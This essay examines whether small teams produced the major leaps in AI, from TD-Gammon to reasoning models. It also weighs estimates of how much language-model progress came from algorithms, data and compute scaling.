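The Toronto team's contribution was to make all of this work together at a size nobody had tried on such a large set of photographs. The network had 60 million parameters and didn't fit on one gaming GPU, so Krizhevsky wrote code that split it across two. Training took five to six days and roughly 5×10¹⁷ FLOP, based on about 4 billion operations per photograph and 90 passes through the set.

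A small team could easily afford two gaming GPUs. But the team also needed ImageNet, which Li's group had paid tens of thousands of online workers to label. Three people could make the leap partly because this labeled data was already available for free. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation were 23 years old at the time of the contest, and within about two years nearly everyone in the field was using them.

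The Transformer also came from a small team, this time inside a large company. In 2016, the best translation networks were recurrent: they read a sentence one word at a time, and no step could start until the previous one had finished. Since 2014, researchers had been adding *attention*, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant words. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported that one form of it improved a recurrent translator by 2.8 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

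*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removed the recurrent part. For every word, a Transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the word "it" might give most of its weight to "cat". The network can make all these comparisons at once, which suits GPUs well.

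"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, lists eight equal contributors. All of them did the work at Google, though one was a student at the University of Toronto. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, and the others designed, built and tested the models. Their best model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The previous best system scored 26.36 and used more than three times as much compute.

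Renting those GPUs for one run would have cost roughly $1,000. The research cost far more, because Vaswani and colleagues tried what they call "countless model variants" before the final model. A small team could still have afforded much of this research, although Google's engineers and software surely helped.

The Transformer's gain of two BLEU points was a good result, but people outside machine translation had little reason to notice it. The Transformer mattered so much because it kept improving as others made it larger. In 2019, five years after researchers introduced attention, Google began using a Transformer to interpret searches.

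### Two leaps that took a large company

AlphaZero revived TD-Gammon's approach with far more compute. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training one algorithm separately on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The algorithm started with the rules of each game but no examples of human play.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the program uses these to search the most promising lines of play. The search usually finds better moves than the network would on its own. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward the search's choices and its estimates toward the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Searching ahead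 also deals with some of the problems Tesauro expected in chess and Go, because the program can check how the pieces interact over the next few moves.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. Once fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Some chess programmers complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an odd time limit, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

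The 13 authors all worked at DeepMind. They used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, which was more computing than any small team could have paid for in 2017. If the chips had run at top speed throughout, they would have performed about 1.5×10²² operations in the full chess run, so the actual number was lower.

Little in AlphaZero's algorithm was new. Two months earlier, DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that already learned this way. Silver and colleagues mostly removed things that only worked for Go, such as treating rotated boards as equivalent and assuming that a game can't end in a draw. In 2017, three researchers in London, Anthony, Tian and Barber, independently published essentially the same idea of a search that teaches a network. They tested it on the much smaller board game Hex, without anything like DeepMind's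 5,000 chips. By 2019, an open-source imitation of AlphaZero, trained on computers lent by volunteers, had won a major computer chess championship.

GPT-3 is the clearest example of a leap with almost no new learning algorithm. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used nearly the same design as GPT-2 but increased the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The one design change was that each word attends only to some of the others in some layers, which reduces computation. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, says that from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and beyond, researchers used larger models and more web text but kept training the models to predict the next word.

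Training GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text) and 300 billion training tokens. The paper had 31 authors, all at OpenAI, and Microsoft provided the computer.

One of the largest jumps was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. Shortly before, other researchers had pointed out that doubling a model's size had gained only 1.5 points on this test, and had argued that more hardware and data weren't the way forward.

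Size explains only part of the jump. Brown and colleagues put several solved examples before each question, which alone raised GPT-3's score from 76.2%. With those examples, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. The same method made their smallest model almost 20 points worse. So the leap depended on a new way of asking questions, which worked only once the model was large enough.

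Before GPT-3, the six people who built GPT-2 had already tried giving a model a task through its prompt, with poor results. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 29.9%. ChatGPT brought the approach to a mass audience in November 2022, almost four years after GPT-2 appeared in February 2019.

### Two ideas that small teams started and larger groups finished

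Diffusion models now produce most AI images, but for several years hardly anyone used them. Four researchers at Stanford and Berkeley introduced them in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss et al., 2015), borrowing the idea from physics. They repeatedly added a little random noise to an image until nothing recognizable remained, then trained a network to undo the noise one small step at a time. Applying the network repeatedly to pure noise produces a new image.

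The first images from diffusion models were blurry, and most researchers preferred a rival method in which one network makes images and another tries to detect fakes. Two small academic teams kept working on this approach. Song and Ermon, at Stanford, published a closely related method in 2019, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel, at Berkeley, simplified the training in 2020.

Researchers usually measure image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On a standard set of small images, Song and Ermon scored 25.3, and Ho's team scored 3.2 a year later. This was a large improvement for this family of methods, but it only matched the best version of the rival method. Ho's team trained that model in less than half a day on a machine comparable to eight data-center GPUs.

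Most people first heard of diffusion models in 2022, when OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and then Stable Diffusion could draw almost anything a user described. Another small team, five researchers in Germany and at the startup Runway, came up with the design behind Stable Diffusion. They ran diffusion on a compressed version of each image, which needed much less computing power. Training still took about 150,000 GPU-hours and cost about $600,000, which the company Stability AI paid. Diffusion had taken seven years to reach the public.

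Reasoning models are harder to assign to a team, because OpenAI, the first company to release one, kept the details of its training method secret. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said the training rewards the model for thinking productively. It reported that o1 scored among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national math olympiad. On the 2024 exam, o1 got 79.2%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model.

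Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how to do it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. A simple program checks each one and gives a reward if the final result is right. A second reward, with the same weight, is for using the correct format. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 answers use the correct format and 4 of them are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

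R1-Zero generated more than 5 million answers this way. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, with more checking and backtracking, though nobody had taught it to do that.

DeepSeek's author list names 18 core contributors and a much larger group of others, but it is unusually specific about who did what. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo created R1-Zero together, and Junxiao Song proposed the training algorithm. Zelikman and three colleagues at Stanford and Google had developed part of the approach in 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. DeepSeek's model drew worldwide attention about three years later, at the start of 2025. According to Vedder, most training compute now goes into this kind of learning.

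Three people could get this far because DeepSeek already had a very good LLM. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP and cost over $5 million. Turning it into R1-Zero cost about $200,000. DeepSeek had also trained V3 on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this exposure allowed the model to come up with plausible solutions, which the new training could then select and improve.

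### The tally

| Leap | Originators | Employer | Training compute (FLOP) | Size of the jump | Years to wide effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 1 | IBM | Under 10¹³ | From 59.4% to 66.2% of games won against Gammontool | 27 (1988–2015) |
| AlexNet | 3 | University of Toronto | 5×10¹⁷ | From 26.2% to 15.3% error on ImageNet | 23 (1989–2012) |
| Transformer | 8 | Google | 2×10¹⁹ | From 26.4 to 28.4 BLEU | 5 (2014–2019) |
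| AlphaZero | 13 | DeepMind | Under 1.5×10²² | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish | 2 (2017–2019) |
| GPT-3 | 31 | OpenAI | 3×10²³ | From 68.0% to 86.4% on LAMBADA | 4 (2019–2022) |
| Diffusion | 4 | Stanford and Berkeley | About 5×10²² for Stable Diffusion | From 25.3 to 3.2 FID | 7 (2015–2022) |
| Reasoning models | 3 at DeepSeek, unknown at OpenAI | DeepSeek and OpenAI | 3×10²⁴, mostly for the underlying LLM | From 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME | 3 (2022–2025) |

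The next table shows separately how often a small team had the idea and how often one completed the leap with compute it could afford. It also shows which judgments are debatable.

| Leap | Did a small team have the idea? | Did a small team with little compute make the leap? |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer | Yes | Yes, but arguably no |
| AlphaZero | No, but arguably yes | No |
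| GPT-3 | No, but arguably yes | No |
| Diffusion | Yes | No, but arguably yes |
| Reasoning models | Yes, but arguably no | No, but arguably yes |
| Total | 5 of 7 (range 4 to 7) | 3 of 7 (range 2 to 5) |

On the first count, the total drops to four if reasoning models are credited to OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knows how many people there had the idea. It rises to seven if AlphaZero's idea is credited to the three researchers in London and GPT-3's to the six who made GPT-2. Small teams had most of the ideas however the doubtful cases are counted.

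The second count is less favorable. The Transformer counts as a yes if the leap was a translation record. If the leap was the language models people later built with it, small machines weren't enough, and the total drops to two. Diffusion becomes a yes if the leap was the good tiny images of 2020 instead of the text-to-image systems of 2022. Reasoning models become a yes if only the extra $200,000 of training counts, because DeepSeek had already published V3 and anyone with enough chips could have started from it.

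Seven cases are too few to give a precise percentage. Even if they were a random sample of all leaps, three out of seven would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 82%.

The kind of leap matters more than the number of leaps. The three clear or fairly clear successes on small machines were in backgammon, labeling photographs and translating between a few languages. A bypass would need a system that does well at a wide range of intellectual work. Only GPT-3 and the reasoning models were advances that broad, and both depended on an LLM that no small team could have paid to train. Byrnes could fairly reply that both are LLMs and that his argument is about a kind of learning that wouldn't need so much compute, but there is no example of it in this history.

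Many of the small teams also had a rich employer. Only AlexNet and diffusion started at universities, and nobody in the table was working alone at home. Tesauro originated TD-Gammon alone, but IBM paid his salary and supplied the workstation. A company can usually see what its own small teams are doing, even if outsiders can't.

The delays seem to be getting shorter. The two oldest ideas took more than 20 years to have a wide effect, and the other five took two to seven. Some of the drop is probably real, since there are now far more researchers, faster chips and free software. But the comparison is also unfair, because the table can't yet include recent ideas that will take decades. An idea from 2014 that needs 25 years won't have a wide effect until 2039. A brain-like algorithm published ten years ago and ignored since would also be missing.

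### The ideas that didn't win

All seven cases are successes, which makes small teams look better than they are. A fair test would also count the small teams whose promising ideas failed.

Capsule networks are a good example because they looked so likely to succeed. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton presented them in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), at the same conference where Vaswani and colleagues presented the Transformer. They were another three-person team, working at Google, and Hinton had been the senior member of the AlexNet team five years before. Someone betting on one of the two papers that year could easily have chosen capsules.

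Capsule networks were meant to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which are good at detecting the parts of an object but bad at keeping track of how the parts fit together. A capsule is a small group of artificial neurons whose combined output indicates whether something, such as a nose, is present and how it is positioned. Each capsule then predicts the position of the larger object that its part might belong to. If the capsules for the nose, mouth and eyes all predict a face in the same place, the network sends their outputs to the capsule for that face. If the predictions conflict, it sends the outputs elsewhere.

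Early results were promising. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the capsule network misclassified 0.25% of the images, compared with 0.39% for an ordinary network built for comparison. It was also much better at separating two digits drawn on top of each other. On small color photographs, however, seven capsule networks working together had an error rate of 10.6%, while the best ordinary networks at the time were below 4%.

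Other researchers wrote hundreds of papers on capsules, but the method never became competitive on large, realistic images. One reason was that standard AI hardware and software ran few operations efficiently beyond those that existing networks used. Barham and Isard, two Google engineers, found in 2019 that a capsule model needed about a quarter as many operations as an ordinary network, yet ran much more slowly and exhausted the chip's memory at smaller sizes. The idea itself may also have been flawed. That same year, Paik, Kwak and Kim tested five ways of deciding where capsules send their outputs, and found that these methods often did worse than splitting the outputs evenly or at random.

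In Byrnes's scenario, the new algorithm is probably very different from an LLM, but it would have to run on chips and software that companies have spent years adapting to Transformers. It could therefore be slower in practice even if it needed fewer operations in theory.

Capsules might still succeed. Nine years after Sutton published his algorithm, it had produced one excellent backgammon program and not much else. But for every idea that succeeded after 20 years, a great many others never worked.

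The 2017 conference accepted 679 papers, one of which introduced the Transformer. Nearly all the others also came from small teams, because most papers in the field have only a few authors. The tally of leaps should therefore be compared with the number of attempts each kind of team made. If small teams made 95% of all serious attempts at a new method (the real share is unknown) and produced five of the seven leaps, then large teams produced the other two from only 5% of the attempts. Each large-team attempt would then have been nearly eight times as likely to succeed as a small-team attempt.

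Large teams don't necessarily have better ideas. Companies tend to put 30 people and a huge computer on something only after a smaller project has shown promise, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Most leaps began with a small team, which is a reason to think that a small team will start the next paradigm, if there is one. But almost no small team produces a leap, so any particular team has very poor odds.

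### Small and large teams in the rest of science

Seven leaps in one field are weak evidence, but a much larger study addresses the same question. Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million scientific papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to find out whether small and large teams do different kinds of work (*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Nature, 2019).

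They measured this with a *disruption* score. Later authors tend to cite a paper that opens a new direction without citing the older work it was based on, but they tend to cite both when the paper develops an existing direction. The score is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the number that cite either or both. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 1 for a paper that completely replaces what came before.

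Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one person to 50, by 70 percentiles for the typical paper, 30 for the typical patent and 50 for the typical software project. Large teams got more citations, and a ten-person team was 50% more likely than a single author to write one of the most cited papers. Single authors were about as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive.

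Wu, Wang and Evans found that individual scientists wrote more disruptive papers when they worked in smaller teams. Most of the link between team size and disruption appeared within individual careers, so it is not mainly due to small teams attracting a different kind of person. Differences in subject and type of research explained only a small part of it.

Large teams may write longer reference lists, which would lower their papers' scores even if the work is just as original, because later papers that cite them would be more likely to cite one of the same references. The score also measures what scientists cite, not what a technology can do. GPT-3 used an old design and would count mainly as development by most standards, yet it improved AI's abilities far more than most disruptive papers did. So the study supports the view that small teams are good at starting new research directions,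 but it isn't evidence that they can finish a leap without help.

The study's findings also match the long waits for recognition in several of the seven histories. Small teams in the study tended to draw on older, less popular ideas and were recognized later, if at all, while large teams tended to build on recent, popular work and got attention quickly.

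## How much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from scaling?

Small teams came up with most of the ideas behind the seven leaps, but training compute grew more than 100-billion-fold between TD-Gammon and the reasoning models. If most of the improvement came from more compute, a small team won't get very far with a clever idea alone. Several research groups have tried to estimate how much came from algorithms and how much from compute, mainly for language models.

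### Measuring an idea in units of compute

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the old method's compute divided by the new method's for the same result.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image recognition. Later networks matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute (about 1.1×10¹⁶ FLOP), and that reduction is the gain from the later methods.

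An algorithm's gain multiplies with growth in compute. If a company uses 100 times more compute and an algorithm with a gain of 10, it gets the same result as it would by running the old algorithm with 1,000 times more compute. Researchers usually divide the credit by counting doublings. In this example, compute supplied 6.6 doublings and the algorithm 3.3, so the algorithm gets a third of the credit.

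For language models, "the same result" usually means the same *loss*. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the actual next token had a low probability. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20.

### The 2024 estimate: 22,000-fold

Ho's team collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to them. In the formula, the loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more data, and each parameter and piece of data counts for a fixed percentage more every year. This yearly increase is the estimate of algorithmic progress. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

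At that rate, algorithms would have produced a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold, so it contributed somewhat more doublings than algorithms did. In a more careful calculation, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to compute. About 93% of the improvement from an early Transformer language model to GPT-3 came from more parameters and data.

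"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the Transformer alone made training 7.2 times more compute-efficient, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. This looks like the world Robin Hanson described in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which many modest improvements add up and no single insight dominates.

The gain of 22,000 came from extending a trend, and no two models in the data differed by anything close to that much. Ho's team warned that some inventions might work only at large scale, and that their formula couldn't distinguish better algorithms from better data.

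### Looking for the gain by experiment

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called *ablation*. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

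| Component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Decides how far to move each parameter at each step | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes the output of each artificial neuron | 1.17× |
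| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the steps during training | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying even these small gains together overstates their combined effect. For the components that separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one, the product is 3.55x, but when the researchers put all the old parts back at once, the difference was only 1.33x. Old parts often work better with each other, and Gundlach's team gives the example of a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T.

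The team also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a running memory of the text it has processed. LSTMs had previously been the standard networks for language. Together, all the changes the team tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Including other papers' estimates for three changes it didn't test (better data, a better way of splitting text into tokens, and a design called mixture of experts) raised the total to about 76-fold. That still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

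### How one invention can look like years of progress

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, at a dozen or more sizes each, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each design, they plotted the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the compute C. In the formula, ^ means "to the power of", and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

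| Design | Scaling law | Compute needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067 | 31,000 times more |
| 2017-style Transformer | loss = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089 | 2,400 times more |
| Modern Transformer | loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093 | 1,700 times more |

The exponents matter most. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer raised the exponent a lot, and the later refinements barely changed it.

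Suppose an old method has exponent a and a new one has exponent b. To find the gain, set the two removable losses equal and solve for the ratio of the old method's compute to the new one's:

> gain = constant × C^(b/a − 1), where C is the compute of the new model

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing with compute, which makes the new method a *scale-dependent* improvement. For the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, the power b/a − 1 is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's gain.

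Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers and then invents nothing for ten years, while training compute doubles every six months, as it did in the period Ho's team studied. Compute grows about a million-fold, and the gain over the LSTM becomes about 95 times larger. Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would show algorithms improving by 58% a year, even though nobody had invented anything since the switch. A comparison with the first Transformer would show no improvement.

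Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result using historical model sizes. A series of modern Transformers of growing size improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, and by 0% when measured against a standard modern Transformer.

It isn't certain that this explains the 2024 estimate. Ho's data include models of different sizes from the same years, so the formula could in principle separate the effect of time from that of size, but newer models were usually larger, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. Ho's team also tried formulas in which the exponents changed, and these fitted about as well as the main one.

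### The Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how researchers divided their compute between model size and training data. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. In 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times as much compute, they recommended making the model 5.4 times as large and using only 1.9 times as much data.

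In 2022, DeepMind found that when training compute grows tenfold, model size and the amount of training text should each grow about 3.2 times. Its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model Gopher but on four times more text, performed better.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found that much of the error arose because Kaplan's team left out some parameters when counting a model's size and did its analysis at small scale, where the omission matters more. A small team could make the same kind of mistake with a new algorithm. Finding Kaplan's mistake also required training many large models.

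### What adds up to the total

Gundlach's team extended its scaling laws to 1.3×10²² FLOP, its figure for a 2023 training budget.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a 2017-style Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352× | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| All scale-independent improvements | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | About 3,360× | 11.7 |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total gain differs between versions of the paper. The version Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a 6,930-fold gain, and a later revision lowered this to 3,360-fold. Compared with Ho's 22,000-fold, the ICML figure leaves a factor of about 3 unexplained and the revised figure leaves 6.5. The share credited to the two changes barely differed between versions. It was 91% in the first version, which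 extended the scaling laws to 2×10²³ FLOP, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper.

The scale-independent gain is much smaller, at 2.6-fold over 11 years. That is about 9% a year, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes is far below other estimates of progress in efficiency.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version to estimate what the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been if training runs had never grown. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, compared with 21,400-fold under the actual growth in compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

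### How far can the extrapolation be trusted?

The LSTM experiments stopped below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total depends on extending a line across five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the total. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller than the team measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the lines agree with the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

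The comparison may also be biased against the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs since. With better settings, large LSTMs might do better than the line predicts.

These problems make the 3,360 figure very uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the conclusion that a few changes produced most of the gain. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of it in every variation the team tried.

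Mixture of experts could strengthen that conclusion. In this design, a network contains many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Gundlach's team assumed a fixed gain of at most 2. Forethought cites two later estimates, 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total gain to nearly 12,000 and leave a gain of about 1.3 from everything that works equally well at all scales.

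### How much was better data?

The loss-based estimates can't measure much of the gain from better data. Training on excellent textbooks may make a model much better at answering questions but only slightly better at predicting ordinary web text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Companies have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text, and increasingly with text written by other models.

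*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this using one public dataset and one published recipe for building and training a model for each year from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the oldest dataset with the newest raised scores by 12.0, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest raised them by 3.7.

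The 3.7-fold gain from better recipes doesn't include the biggest invention, the Transformer, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2, already used it. The gains from recipes and datasets also overlap. Together, the newest recipe and dataset multiplied efficiency by about 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over the whole period, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44.

The effect of data may be smaller in the largest models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so its training text should be chosen carefully. Patel and Han suspect that a very large model can learn nearly everything it is given, and that strict filtering could hurt it by leaving too little text. They also think that work on model design mattered. Much of that work went into preventing very large training runs from failing, which made it possible to use more compute but did not improve the results from a small amount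 of it.

A small team can copy a public dataset as easily as a published algorithm, but the best data increasingly come from paid experts and larger models, both of which are expensive.

### Post-training and Epoch AI's guess

Gundlach's experiments cover only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out *post-training*, which includes teaching models to follow instructions and to reason. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times as much pretraining compute, though these models also cost much more to run.

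Post-training may also depend on scale. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, needed a strong LLM to start from. Forethought thinks such methods probably work better in larger models, but knows of no conclusive evidence.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, tried to include everything in his estimate in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. He guessed that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his answer might change depending on the day.

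The guess of tenfold progress a year would mean that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' quite similar designs. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependence explain much of the difference, but doubts that they explain all of it.

Some of the apparent gain comes from *distillation*, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. One early example kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency if you don't count the compute used to train the larger model. It lets a small team catch up with little compute, but it doesn't help much in overtaking everyone, because somebody has to build the better model first.

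### Byrnes's breakdown and the $73 GPT-2

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the history of LLMs differently. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have a combined gain of less than 10, apart from the Transformer itself and the correct choice of settings such as Chinchilla's. That is about 30% a year. He lists four other kinds of progress separately:

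- Methods that let a model handle much longer texts. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
- Adjustments to particular chips and software. These can save a lot at first, but they have a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that give models new abilities, such as learning to reason or to work with images. He doesn't think a gain in efficiency describes these well.

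He checked this against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2's training in 2019. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight GPUs and costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
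| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× |
| Adjustments to chips and software | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Total | 600× |

Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account could fit, and didn't measure them. The later experiment by Patel and Han partially checks them, since it also started from GPT-2. It found gains of 3.7 for recipes and 12 for data, reasonably close to his 5 and 8.

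Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and its use of each chip falls from 60% to 40% of the maximum. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company might call that a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, although it is only getting what it expected from the chips. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training LLMs than he does.

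Readers of the essay objected that Gundlach's team had tested only a handful of components, while recent Chinese models use dozens of others. One of them, an optimizer called Muon, may give a gain of about 2 by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper was meant to explain progress only up to 2023. Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5 to 10 after these comments.

Byrnes wants to know how quickly researchers get close to the best a method can do. If the LLM's core algorithm neared its maximum efficiency soon after its invention, a brain-like algorithm might too, and little research would then separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. But this supports his case only if the first version already needs little compute. If it needed 1,000 lifetimes' worth of compute, as Greenblatt suggested, and its core algorithm then improved as slowly as Byrnes thinks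 the LLM's did, only large companies could afford it for many years.

### Progress at the frontier

It is easier to reproduce an existing ability at lower cost than to reach a new one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 LLMs released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute of the best models grew about 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared by the whole field produced only a 7.5-fold gain. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

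At lower levels of performance, better methods mattered much more. Among large developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Even within a single company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the progress from training models to reason.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Under a fixed scaling law, steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. So OpenAI probably found better algorithms or data, or increased its compute much faster than before,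 but we can't separate these causes using the loss record alone.

Pretraining loss also misses a lot of progress. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that this measure doesn't reflect the later stage in which models learn from rewards.

The estimates look less contradictory side by side, because they count different things.

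| Source | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | All pretraining progress, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining algorithms, as compute grows | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scale-independent improvements only | 1.09× |
| Byrnes | The core algorithm after the Transformer | 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Model recipes after GPT-2, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24× |
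| Patel and Han | Public datasets, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.51× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5× |
| Epoch AI | Everything, including post-training | 10× (2 to 50) |

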